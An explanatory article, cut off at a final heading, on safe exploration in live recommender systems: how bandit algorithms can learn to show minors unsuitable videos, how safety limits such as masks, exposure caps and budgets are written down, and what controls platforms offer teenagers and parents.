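# Safe exploration in live recommender systems: learning what users want without showing minors unsuitable content

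## How a live recommender explores, and why that can be unsafe

A recommender system is software that picks what each user of a website or app sees, such as the next video, the top news story or the products on a shop's front page. Some recommenders learn only from records of past behaviour, while a live recommender also learns as it runs. It shows an item, records whether the user watched or skipped it, and adjusts its later choices. Nobody can know how users will respond to a new item until some of them have seen it, so the system sometimes has to show items that do not look best on current evidence, which is called exploration.

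Safe exploration means exploring without doing harm. A bad guess usually wastes a slot when the user is an adult, but it may show a child pornography or graphic violence. What a child would watch and what the platform ought to show the child are separate unknowns, and the standard methods of live learning deal only with the first.

### The learning loop

The usual mathematical model is the contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts can learn about each one only by playing it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives a news website as a simple example. When a visitor arrives, the site picks one headline to show and records whether the visitor clicks, but it gets no data on whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different headline.

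Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, wrote the loop down for the Yahoo front page. Each round t runs as follows:

1. The learner observes the context (the user and the moment) and the set of items available.
2. It chooses one item, aₜ. The general word for such a choice is an action, or an "arm".
3. It receives a reward for that item, for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and learns nothing about the items it left out.
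4. It updates its estimates with the new observation.

A policy is the rule that turns a context into a choice, or into probabilities over choices. Researchers score a policy by its regret, the reward it loses by comparison with the best policy in some stated class. If bₜ is the item with the highest expected reward in round t, the regret over T rounds is

R(T) = E[ Σ r(t, bₜ) ] − E[ Σ r(t, aₜ) ]

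where E stands for the expected value and both sums run from round 1 to round T. Reward is the only thing in this formula. If the item with the highest expected reward is one that a child should never see, regret still treats it as the right answer.

### Why platforms explore at all

A learner that never explores, and always takes the item with the best record so far, can get stuck on a mediocre item. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulates three items with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the learner happens to try the worst item twice and succeeds both times, its estimate for that item settles towards 0.7. Its estimates for the two untried items stay at 0.5, so it never tries them. Many current recommenders run this risk. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) notes that the popular neural-network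 designs do not explore and may get stuck on a poor policy.

On a large platform, the same effect shapes the whole library. Users respond only to what they see, the system trains on those responses, and most uploads are never shown. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy on a short-video platform with billions of users, reserving some slots for fresh and little-watched videos. They divided both users and videos between the two arms of the experiment, because with a shared library the control group (the users who did not get the change) would also have benefited. After its exploratory boost, a video had to compete without the reserved slots. The number of videos that then gathered more than 100 positive interactions within seven days was 119% higher in the exploring arm, and the number passing 1,000 was 58.5% higher.

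Su and colleagues also acknowledge that showing content the system is less certain about often lowers engagement in the short term. Creators and later viewers benefit, but the viewer who receives the trial item bears the harm if it is a poor match. That harm is usually thirty seconds of boredom, but it is more serious when the viewer is a child and the item is unsuitable.

### Three ways to explore

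The simplest method sets aside a fixed share of rounds, ε, for random choice, and is known as ε-greedy. Write μ̂(a) for the average reward of item a so far, and K for the number of items:

with probability 1 − ε, choose the item with the largest μ̂(a); with probability ε, choose any of the K items, each equally likely

Airbnb runs this rule live on the cover photos of its listings. *OptiCover* (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026) sets ε at 0.1 and draws the random picks only from photos that have passed filters for quality and honest depiction of the property. The rule is robust but wasteful, because it keeps giving items the same share of trials even when there is strong evidence that they are bad.

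A different approach is optimism about uncertain items. The learner adds a bonus to each item's average, and the bonus shrinks as evidence comes in:

choose the item with the largest μ̂(a) + α/√n(a)

Here n(a) is the number of times the learner has shown the item, and α sets the size of the bonus. The sum is an upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives this family of algorithms its name. Li and colleagues extended the idea to use features of the user and the article. Their algorithm, LinUCB, got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit without context on more than 33 million logged events from Yahoo. *Online Matching* (2023) reports that YouTube later used a variant of LinUCB in its live system to show viewers fresh videos.

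Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by drawing at random from the learner's own uncertainty. For an item with s watches and f skips, the learner describes the unknown watch rate by a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as the counts grow. In each round it does this:

draw θ(a) from Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) for every item, and choose the item with the largest draw

Russo and colleagues give an example with three items. The learner has shown the first two 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks the first item about 82% of the time, the third 18%, and the second almost never. An ε-greedy learner would divide its random trials equally among the three, so it would keep wasting some on the second item, which is already known to be worse than the first.

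Practical details determine which exploration method a platform can use. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that picks the still image for each of billions of short videos. The system does not use UCB because viewing data arrives late, and a rule without randomness would show everyone watching at the same time the same frame until new data arrived. Thompson sampling raised a composite measure of satisfied clicks by 1.72% compared with a fixed default frame. Purely random choice among the same candidates lowered it by 0.86%, which gives some idea of how much undirected exploration can reduce satisfaction even when every candidate has been through a quality model and safety classifiers.

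### A 13-year-old's feed

To see how these methods behave without safety constraints, suppose a 13-year-old opens a video app that can show four items. The watch rates are unknown to the learner at the start, and it has no information at all about suitability.

| Video | Chance that the user watches it | Suitable for a 13-year-old? |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.30 | Yes |
| Football clip | 0.25 | Yes |
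| New upload, no label | 0.40 | Nobody knows yet |
| Horror clip rated 18 | 0.90 | No |

With the setting Airbnb uses, an ε-greedy learner chooses at random on 10% of rounds. Before the learner knows how appealing the horror clip is, the clip appears only through random choice, in a quarter of those rounds, or 2.5% of all rounds. Over 100 videos, it has about a 92% chance of appearing at least once. When it does, the user will probably watch it. A single watch gives it an average of 1.0, higher than anything else in the feed, so the learner starts to prefer it. From then on, the clip appears in 92.5% of rounds, made up of the 90% that go to the item with the highest average and the clip's 2.5% share from random choice.

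Exploration finds the unsafe clip, but nearly all of the exposure comes afterwards, when the learner repeats the clip because it earns reward. Turning exploration down is therefore a poor safeguard. If the learner chooses at random on 1% of rounds instead of 10%, the clip at first appears on only 0.25% of rounds, but after its discovery it appears on 99.25%. A learner that pools data across users may not need to explore on this child at all, since it can learn the clip's appeal from other people's feeds.

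The more sophisticated methods show the horror clip sooner. Under optimism, an item with no showings has an unlimited bonus, so the horror clip is certain to appear within the first four rounds. The learner then shows it again even if the user skips it. With α = 1, a clip shown once and skipped scores 0 + 1 = 1.0, while a cartoon with a hundred showings and an average of 0.30 scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40.

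Thompson sampling depends heavily on its starting assumption. If the learner has already estimated the other three watch rates well when the horror clip enters the pool, a draw from the clip's default starting curve, Beta(1, 1), which is flat between 0 and 1, beats the new upload's 0.40 about 60% of the time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine this weakness on the games platform Roblox in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*. Using the flat curve means in effect assuming that every new item succeeds half the time, which is far too high, and large systems often update only every two to eight hours, so the feed depends on that assumption until the next update.

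The remedy adjusts the starting curve so that a new item's draw beats the current best item's draw with a chosen probability. In a 20-day live test on game thumbnails with that probability set at 10%, the share of impressions that went to thumbnails that eventually lost fell from 64.1% to 50.6%. Roblox launched the 10% version rather than the 3% one, partly because game developers could barely see a 3% trial on their dashboards. This method controls how much traffic an untested item gets at first, but it doesn't protect against an unsuitable item that turns out to be popular.

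Regret makes the learner's feed look better than it is. Once the ε-greedy learner has discovered the horror clip, its average watch rate is about 0.86 against a best possible 0.90, a regret of about 44 per 1,000 rounds. A policy that shows the cartoon every time has a regret of 600. By this measure, the feed that is 92.5% horror is close to ideal and the harmless one is a failure. Comparing against the best permitted policy is more sensible, but the horror feed beats that policy, so its regret becomes negative. Neither comparison measures how often the learner shows forbidden clips, so evaluators have to count those showings separately.

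Telling the learner the user's age would not fix this, because a feature only sharpens the prediction of clicks. A learner given the user's age will find out more quickly that 13-year-olds watch the horror clip. Yahoo's system included age, in ten bands, among the features that Li and colleagues used, but its random choices were harmless because they came from a pool that human editors had curated. Airbnb and Google filter their pools automatically. A filter that removes forbidden items before the learner chooses is called a mask, and it will keep the horror clip from a 13-year-old as long as the clip's rating and the user's age are both right.

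The unlabelled upload is harder. It is the most appealing item apart from the horror clip, and blocking it may mean blocking something harmless. The learner can't find out by showing it, because a watch counts as 1 whether the video was harmless or not. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, discuss an extreme version called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad, and the learner can only guess because nothing distinguishes them in advance. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without some further assumption. In a recommender, the missing information has to come from a source outside the loop, such as a label, a classifier or a human reviewer.

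### Where the term comes from

The term "safe exploration" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error and its actions change the situation it faces next. Early work was mainly concerned with robots. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that existing guarantees assumed a system could eventually get from any state to any other, whereas most physical machines would break first. They therefore defined safety in terms of being able to return to earlier states, and tested their method on a problem of exploring Martian terrain. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) started instead from the fact that maximising the average outcome does not prevent rare disasters. Its algorithm took a policy already known to be safe and tried small random variations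 on it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then gave the topic a section in a broader list of research problems. It criticised exploration by random choice or optimism because such methods "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations". Hard-coding rules against dangerous behaviour works, it argued, when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. That condition holds for the horror clip but not for the unlabelled upload. The remedies it listed included learning in simulation, staying inside a region known to be safe, and asking a human before risky steps. However, a learner may explore too often or too fast for human checks to keep up.

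Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to live recommendation soon afterwards in *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation*, which demonstrated a film recommender that learned behavioural limits from observation and kept to them while still responding to reward. A later review, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), defined safe exploration broadly as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. Its main examples were self-driving car accidents, which it attributed more to neglect of safety procedures than to any failure of the learning algorithm.

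Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety works poorly for a video feed. It counts everything the feed does as safe because the feed can always go back to cartoons in the next round, even though the viewer cannot unsee a video.

### Four meanings of "safety"

Work on recommenders and bandits uses the word for at least four different conditions, and a system can satisfy one while failing another badly.

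The strictest safety condition is that the system never shows a forbidden item. Russo and colleagues describe the small change that Thompson sampling needs to meet it, which is to pick the largest draw from a list of admissible actions instead of from all actions. Showing a horror clip to a 13-year-old even once in a thousand rounds breaks this condition, however good the later recommendations are. Parents and regulators probably have something like this in mind for pornography.

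A second meaning of "safe" is that some measure of harm stays below a threshold, usually on average or with high probability. Suppose the measure is the share of rounds that show an 18-rated video, and the threshold is 3%. The ε-greedy feed passes at first, when the share is 2.5%, but fails once it has discovered the clip. This condition suits material whose harm is a matter of degree, but not material that should never appear, because it allows some of that material to be shown.

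Safety can also mean that overall performance stays above a floor, often the performance of the policy already in use. This protects the platform and the average user from a bad new algorithm, but it does not necessarily protect a child. Russo and colleagues describe a floor of this kind, which they call "caution", where the learner may take only actions whose expected reward reaches a set level. If that level were 0.30 in the example, the learner could not show the football clip, whose expected reward is 0.25, but it could show the horror clip, whose expected reward is well above 0.30. The floor would help the child only if the reward accounted for the harm, and a count of watches does not.

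The last meaning concerns repeated exposure, where a sequence of videos can cause harm even if no single video breaks a rule. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) describes "harmful pathways" on which children see increasingly extreme content over time. It adds that recommenders may associate videos promoting eating disorders with videos about recovering from them, so a teenager looking for help can end up being shown videos that promote the disorder. Limiting this kind of harm requires tracking what the user has already seen, which the basic bandit loop does not do because it treats each round as a new choice.

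## How a safety limit is written down

Software can enforce a safety limit only if someone states the limit in terms the software can check. The common approach is to define, for each context x, a set F(x) of items that the learner may show. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, call the items in this set feasible actions and measure regret against the best of them. The hard part is deciding which items belong in F(x), especially when nobody has examined them, as with the unlabelled upload in the 13-year-old's feed.

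### Lists, ratings and risk scores

The simplest limit is a list B of banned items. If A is the set of all available items, then

F(x) = the items in A that are not in B

Putting the horror clip on the list of banned items leaves the cartoon, the football clip and the unlabelled upload in the feed. Any new item also gets through until somebody bans it. A list of approved items instead keeps new items out until somebody clears them. According to YouTube's *Kids & Teens* page, parents of younger children can block a video or a whole channel, and in YouTube Kids, an app for children of 12 and under, they can approve the content themselves.

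A rule on attributes saves anyone from having to list items one by one. "No item rated 18 for anyone under 18" becomes

F(x) = the items a in A for which rating(a) < 18 or age(x) ≥ 18

This line covers any number of videos and users, but it needs a convention for missing ratings. Treating a missing rating as 0 sends the new upload to the 13-year-old, while treating it as 18 keeps it out. On a platform where most uploads carry no rating, that convention affects far more videos than the rule itself. YouTube applies this kind of rule to age-restricted videos, which only users it has verified or inferred to be over 18 can watch.

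*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates explicit limits, which a program can check with a formula, from implicit ones, for which it must first learn a function. Lists and ratings are explicit. A threshold on a predicted risk score is implicit:

F(x) = the items a in A for which q(a, x) ≤ τ

Here q(a, x) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that item a is unsuitable for this user. Suppose the new upload scores 0.12. A threshold τ of 0.10 blocks it and a threshold of 0.15 lets it through. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, 12 of every 100 uploads with that score are unsuitable, so whoever picks 0.15 has accepted those 12. (Real classifiers make further mistakes of their own.)

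De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, choose the threshold from past data instead of by hand. Their system keeps items that score at least λ, so a higher λ is stricter, and it picks the lowest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

In this formula, n is the number of past users in a calibration sample, R̂(λ) is the average share of flagged items in their recommendations at setting λ, and α is the largest share the platform will tolerate. If α is 2%, the flagged share in the sample can be at most about 1.9% with 999 users, but only about 1.0% with 99, because a small sample can have a low share by chance. If future users resemble the sample, the expected share of flagged items in their recommendations is at most α.

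The videos users flag are not always the ones that are unsuitable for them. A 13-year-old who enjoys a horror clip, for example, will probably not flag it. De Toni and colleagues studied data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, on 7,601 users who had given negative feedback. More than 95% of them flagged at most one video in a hundred, and watch times followed much the same pattern for flagged videos as for the rest. Kuaishou also showed about 8% of these users a video they had already flagged, which a personal banned list would have prevented.

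### Examples from a parent or reviewer

Many parents would find it easier to judge particular videos than to write a rule. The limit then consists of examples (xᵢ, aᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is 1 if the parent would allow item aᵢ in context xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The software looks for a rule g that reproduces these judgments:

g(xᵢ, aᵢ) = yᵢ for every example i

Suppose the parent allows the cartoon and the football clip and forbids the horror clip. "Nothing rated 18" fits all three judgments, but so does "nothing frightening". If the new upload is a ghost story for children, the first rule allows it and the second forbids it, and the parent's examples don't show which rule is right. A video like the ghost story is therefore the most useful one to ask the parent about next. The film recommender that Balakrishnan and colleagues built learned its limits from examples of this kind.

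### Caps on repeated exposure

All the limits so far judge each item separately. Suppose the app also has a stock of melancholy videos about break-ups and loneliness, each of them acceptable for a 13-year-old. A parent might object to forty in a row without objecting to any one of them. Let m(a) be 1 for a melancholy video and 0 for any other. The rule "at most two melancholy videos in any ten" is then

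m(aₜ₋₉) + m(aₜ₋₈) + … + m(aₜ) ≤ 2 for every round t

If the third and seventh videos are melancholy, the learner can't show another melancholy video until the thirteenth place. At the twelfth, the ten-place window still includes both earlier ones, but at the thirteenth it covers places 4 to 13 and includes only the seventh. A video that was forbidden in twelfth place is therefore permitted in thirteenth. Pacchiano and colleagues call such limits history-dependent, in contrast to "stage-wise" limits, which apply to each round independently.

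The word "any" matters because software that counts in fixed blocks of ten can place melancholy videos ninth and tenth in one block and first and second in the next. Each block contains only two, but the child sees four in a row. Even the stricter version limits only the proportion of melancholy videos, not the total, so a teenager who watches 500 short videos in a day can still see 100 melancholy ones.

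Limiting the total requires a budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a cap on a running total is equivalent to a limit in each round, as long as the software tracks what is left. If c(a) is the cost of item a and ηₜ is the remaining budget, the rule without discounting is

show item a only if c(a) ≤ ηₜ, then set ηₜ₊₁ = ηₜ − c(aₜ)

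Suppose the budget for the evening is 2, a melancholy video counts as 1, and a mildly sad one counts as 0.5. After showing one of each, the learner has 0.5 left, so it may show another mildly sad video but no more melancholy ones.

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later costs, multiplying each by a factor such as 0.9 for every round that has passed. That is a mistake here, because the cap is meant to prevent repetition. With a factor of 0.9, an endless run of melancholy videos from the thirtieth place onwards has less than half the total cost of a single one in first place.

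The right cap may also differ between users. *First, do no harm* (2026) simulated a recommender whose cap tightens as a viewer becomes more vulnerable. A standard recommender filled about 10% of its top ten places with harmful items, whatever the viewer's state. As the simulated viewer's crisis worsened, the modified recommender cut this share to zero and recommended more therapeutic items, but it predicted the viewer's choices somewhat less accurately. A live platform would first have to work out how vulnerable each viewer was, which a simulation can assume.

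### Expected, realised and average cost

A system can satisfy a numerical limit in one sense and break it in another. Let the horror clip cost 1 and everything else 0, with a threshold τ of 0.03. Three conditions sound alike:

- **Expected cost:** E[c(aₜ)] ≤ τ in every round, averaging over the learner's own random choice.
- **Realised cost:** c(aₜ) ≤ τ in every round, with certainty.
- **Average cost:** (1/T) Σ c(aₜ) ≤ τ, summing over all T rounds.

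Over 100 videos, different feeds fare as follows:

| Feed | Expected cost | Realised cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of the horror clip every time | Passes | Fails in 87% of sessions | Passes in 86% of sessions |
| Horror clip in places 50, 51 and 52, cartoons otherwise | Fails three times | Fails three times | Passes |
| Cartoons and football only | Passes | Passes | Passes |

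Only the realised limit requires that unsuitable content is never shown to minors. Pacchiano and colleagues relax a limit that must hold with high probability to one on expected cost, because the stricter version often makes a learner too cautious. That is sensible for limiting irritating notifications, but much less so for keeping children from seeing pornography.

Averaging over users can hide even more. If a platform shows 98 children no horror clips and two children only horror clips, the average share across all 100 is 2%, well below the threshold.

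A per-round limit can also fail to prevent harm that builds up gradually. If each melancholy video has a harm score of 0.2 and the limit per round is 0.3, a feed of only melancholy videos never exceeds the limit. An average limit of 0.1 would rule out that feed.

Limits on a running total have another weakness, which *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018) describes as cancellation. If the software adds up c(aₜ) − τ, each cartoon contributes −0.03 and the horror clip contributes 0.97, so 33 cartoons offset one horror clip. The paper instead counts only the excess over τ in each round, squared so that large breaches weigh more. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) also counts only the excess, but it lets the total keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A learner that showed 100 horror clips in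 its first 10,000 videos and 1,000 in its first million would be on track to meet that standard.

Designers can sometimes get a strict limit by tightening the number in a looser one. The chance that the horror clip appears in a session is never greater than the expected number of times it appears there. Designers can therefore keep the clip out of 99% of 100-video sessions by holding the expected number to 0.01 per session, or one showing in 10,000 videos. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar result for robots and notes that the two limits are still not equivalent. For example, if one session in 100 shows the clip five times and the others never show it, 99% of sessions are clean but the expected number is 0.05, which is above the 0.01 limit.

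A limit should also specify when it starts to apply. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that guarantee safety during learning from those that guarantee it only after learning has converged. Most of the methods in popular open-source packages use formulations associated with the second, weaker guarantee, which does little to protect users while a live recommender is learning from them.

### What platforms tell teenagers and parents

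Large platforms combine these forms of limit. YouTube's *Best practices for teen content* lists five themes that it considers potentially harmful to some teenagers in repetition, though often harmless in a single video:

- narrow body standards and comparisons
- dangerous acts and negative behaviours
- bullying, hate and disrespect
- wealth obsession and misconceptions
- aggressive and intimidating behaviour

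YouTube uses an exposure cap to reduce repeated recommendations of videos about idealised bodies to teenagers, but the page describing the cap gives no numerical limit. YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and tweens* explains the choice of a cap over a ban by citing members of the company's advisory committee, who argue that choosing what to watch is healthy for teenagers but that frequent messages about idealised bodies can affect how some see themselves. The document also describes a cap on repeated videos of intimidation and fights without contact, alongside an existing ban on minors viewing certain videos of physical fights.

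Instagram puts users under 18 in a "13+" setting by default, and they need a parent's permission to leave it. Meta, which owns Instagram, took the idea from film ratings. In March 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the US film industry body behind those ratings, Meta revised *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) to make clear that the association neither rates nor endorses anything on Instagram. The comparison with films therefore describes only what Meta is aiming for. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reports that nine in ten teenagers have stayed in the setting, but this is weak evidence that the categories are well chosen, because teenagers can't leave without a parent's permission.

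The same June 2026 announcement describes a test to stop teenagers from repeatedly seeing certain content. Campaign Asia's *Meta rolls out global 13+ content restrictions for teens* mentions session limits on topics such as nutrition, weightlifting and anxiety. Parents can also choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, which filters more material. MediaPost's *Instagram Begins 'PG-13' Content Restrictions For Teen Accounts* reports that this setting also removes comments.

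*A decade of building for teens and families* (2026) describes three content levels that parents of pre-teens can choose from on YouTube: Explore, Explore More and Most of YouTube. Parents can also set a daily limit on Shorts, the feed of short videos, as low as zero minutes. For teenagers, supervision is voluntary and mainly informs parents about the videos and comments their teenagers post.

In November 2026, Pinterest added a different kind of control, which lets parents adjust how much AI-generated content appears in a teenager's recommendations. If a parental passcode is switched on, the teenager needs permission to make the setting less restrictive. *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes Pinterest as one of the first major platforms to offer this for a general feed. The control resembles a limit on average exposure, but it applies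 to how an image was made, not to what it shows. It therefore counts a harmless AI-generated drawing towards the total but not a frightening photograph.

In December 2026 Instagram began letting teenagers in the US opt out of its algorithm. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes this as the first part of a legal settlement over social media harms. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well any of these controls work. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student who compared five platforms, found little understanding of how they label content or how the tools change feeds, according to *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (Annenberg School for Communication).

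### Who decides what is unsuitable

In these examples, companies define the categories, with advice from experts and feedback from parents, and parents choose among the available settings. Some laws also name categories. *Recommending With, Not For* argues for bringing in a wider range of people to identify harms together. Teenagers have an obvious claim to be included, since they are exposed to what gets through and miss out on what is blocked.

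Broad categories can block material that teenagers need. A limit on "anxiety" can catch advice on coping with it, and a ban on "gore" can remove news footage of a war. A category such as "sexual themes" may include sexual health advice or a video about coming out as gay, depending on how the platform defines it. Better classifiers would not solve this, because the problem is in how the category is defined. If 1,000 videos mention self-harm and 900 of them are news reports or recovery stories, a ban on the topic, applied with perfect accuracy, blocks all 1,000.

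One option is to define the category by how a video treats its subject. YouTube does this for eating disorders, where it keeps minors from certain personal accounts that share behaviour viewers could imitate. This definition allows recovery stories but is harder to apply than a ban on the whole topic. Another option is a cap, which lets a teenager see some videos about anxiety but not an unbroken stream of them. A cap still counts helpful and harmful videos with the same label equally, so it can withhold a helpful one when the quota is full.

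Defenders of broad categories can also argue that showing a child unsuitable content is a worse error than blocking a useful video, because a child can look elsewhere for a missing health video but cannot unsee pornography. This argument is persuasive for pornography, but much weaker when the limit blocks health information from a teenager who has nowhere else to ask. In practice, a bandit learner also gets no feedback on items it does not show, so the platform cannot tell from the learner's data how many useful videos the limit has blocked. To find out, the platform needs people to review a sample of blocked items.

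Letting parents loosen the setting helps families that disagree with the platform's default, but it does little for a gay teenager who cannot ask their parents to change it.

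## Hard limits: removing forbidden items before the learner chooses

Once a platform defines the permitted set F(x), the simplest way to enforce it is a mask, which removes all other items before the learner chooses. Designers write masks by hand or train a model to produce them, according to *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025). A mask is a hard limit because the learner cannot choose a removed item, however high its predicted reward.

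### The algorithm and its guarantee

For each slot in the feed, the system does the following:

1. It gathers the candidates from every source that can fill the slot.
2. It reads the context xₜ, including the user's age band and recent viewing.
3. It deletes every candidate outside F(xₜ). Call the remaining list Cₜ.
4. If Cₜ is empty, it switches to a fallback that obeys the same limit.
5. Otherwise it runs its usual exploration method on Cₜ alone.
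6. It shows the chosen item and logs the choice, its probability, the list Cₜ and the user's response.

The log must include the whole list because, from a record of choices alone, no one can tell whether an item that never appears was unpopular or masked.

All three exploration methods choose only from the list they receive. An ε-greedy learner draws its random picks from Cₜ, while UCB and Thompson sampling compare only the scores of items in Cₜ. So for any of them,

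P(aₜ = a) = 0 for every item a outside F(xₜ)

and the expected number of violations over T rounds is a sum of T zeros. The argument makes no use of rewards, so it holds on the learner's first day, when its estimates may be badly wrong, and it holds for any value of ε. It does depend on correct labels and ages.

Many neural-network recommenders give each item a score s(a) and convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. The masked version is

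π(a | x) = exp(s(a)) / Σ exp(s(b)) for a in Cₜ, and 0 for every other item

where the sum runs over the items b in Cₜ. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2020 proof by Huang and Ontañón that masking at this point leaves the training signal unbiased. Its own subject is training without a mask. There, the corrections for invalid actions spread through shared features and suppress valid actions in situations the learner has not yet met. A recommender that had to learn to avoid the horror clip might in the same way mark down a harmless ghost story. Penalties are also weaker than a mask in principle. *VAM* (2026), which tests masks on chess, shows that a penalty becomes equivalent to a hard mask only as it grows to infinity.

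### What the mask costs

If the mask treats a missing rating as 18, the 13-year-old's feed contains only the cartoon, with a watch rate of 0.30, and the football clip, with 0.25. Without the mask, the platform could show the horror clip, which has the highest watch rate at 0.90. The mask therefore reduces watches by 0.60 per round, or 600 in 1,000 rounds.

Most of that loss is unavoidable under any rule that protects the child. If the unlabelled upload turns out to be suitable, the best permitted item has a true value of 0.40. In that case, 500 of the 600 lost watches come from excluding the horror clip, and the other 100 come from not knowing what the upload contains.

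Regret against the best permitted policy need not rise at all. With ε at 0.1, a learner that has settled on the cartoon shows it on 95% of rounds and the football clip on 5%. Its average watch rate is 0.2975, which is a regret of 2.5 per 1,000 rounds against always showing the cartoon. The unmasked learner had a regret of about 44 per 1,000 against always showing the horror clip. (The gap flatters the mask somewhat, because the cartoon and the football clip are so close in appeal that choosing the wrong one costs little.)

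Theorists call problems where the available actions change from round to round "sleeping bandits", because an unavailable action is "asleep". *Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial Rewards* (2020) measures regret, which is how far the learner falls short of the best rule for choosing among the available actions. It proves that regret grows no faster than roughly √T over T rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that chance decides which actions are available. This fits users of different ages arriving at random reasonably well, but not an exposure cap, where the learner's earlier choices determine what is available.

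*Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (2024) does not assume that item availability or rewards are random. It compares the learner with each item separately, counting only the rounds in which that item was available. The learner is therefore not penalized for withholding the horror clip from a child, because the clip is unavailable in those rounds.

### Where the filter sits

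A large recommender retrieves candidates, scores them, sorts them and shows the top few. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains that conventional systems enforce rules either by narrowing the search in advance or by filtering its results. According to TikTok's introduction to its recommendation system, only videos that have passed moderation can enter the pool for the main feed, and further rules apply later. The notes that X (2026) published with the code for its For You feed describe two sets of filters. The system removes posts with muted keywords or from blocked accounts before scoring, but it filters out violence and gore after selecting the top posts.

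A late filter protects the viewer as well as an early one, but it can leave slots in the feed empty. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of X's code, reports that the system selects 50 posts and shows 35, which leaves 15 spare to cover late removals. If 40% of the selected posts were unsuitable for a 13-year-old, only 30 would remain and the feed would be five short. The running example has one slot and no spares. A learner that has learned from adult viewers how appealing the horror clip is picks it on 92.5% of rounds and the unlabelled upload on another 2.5%, so a late filter would leave the slot empty on 95% of rounds.

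A second check just before display is still useful, because moderators may restrict a video after retrieval. The log then has to record what the viewer saw. If it records a removed video as shown, the learner will count the missing response as a skip.

The mask that removes forbidden items has to act on the blended list of candidates, because masking only one source leaves the others unfiltered. On Facebook Reels, for example, several sources propose videos, the system blends and ranks the proposals, and new videos have their own quota, according to *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024). Videos shown under such a quota must also pass through the mask.

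Some newer recommenders have no candidate list to filter. They generate an item's identifier piece by piece, as a chatbot generates a sentence, so the mask has to act on each piece. If every video whose identifier begins 7-4 has an 18 rating, the system must rule out 4 after generating 7. *LEGIT* (2026) deals with whole pages, where the permitted items depend on what the page already contains. It tried three ways of expressing this limit in existing software. The exact version would not compile, and an interpreter was 100 times slower. A simplified version ran without errors but forbade nothing, accepting all 6 × 10¹⁷ combinations of items.

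### Other routes to the same video

Masking the main feed does not stop an app from showing a child forbidden videos in other ways. For instance, when the ranking service fails, an app may fall back on a stored list of popular videos. If that list ranks videos by watch rate across all users, the horror clip would be at the top. Autoplay can also show forbidden videos if separate software picks the next video by its similarity to the last one.

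Cached results can let forbidden items through in less obvious ways. X reuses a short-lived cache of candidates for requests that arrive close together to save computation. On a shared tablet, a list prepared for a parent could reach the child who uses the tablet next, and any cached list may include a video that moderators restricted a minute ago. The system can prevent both problems by storing the age band with each cached list and running the mask again just before display.

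Search suggestions are phrases, so a filter that checks video ratings does not examine them. In July and August 2025, the campaign group Global Witness set up TikTok accounts with the birth dates of 13-year-olds and switched on restricted mode, which is meant to exclude sexually suggestive content. The BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report* recounts that the app suggested sexualised search terms before the researchers had searched for anything, and that the terms led to pornography. TikTok responded by removing videos and changing its suggestions. In a filing covering late 2025 with California's attorney general, TikTok lists searches, search suggestions and hashtags among what it blocks or redirects.

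A mask must block some content on more routes than other content. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, distinguishes material that under-18s must not be able to reach at all, such as pornography, from material that platforms must not push in children's feeds, such as violent videos. A platform therefore needs one mask for the whole app and a stricter one for recommendations. Snap's *Content Recommendation Eligibility* makes a similar distinction for users of all ages, allowing some content to stay on Snapchat for friends or subscribers but not be eligible for wider recommendation.

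### Counting what the user has already seen

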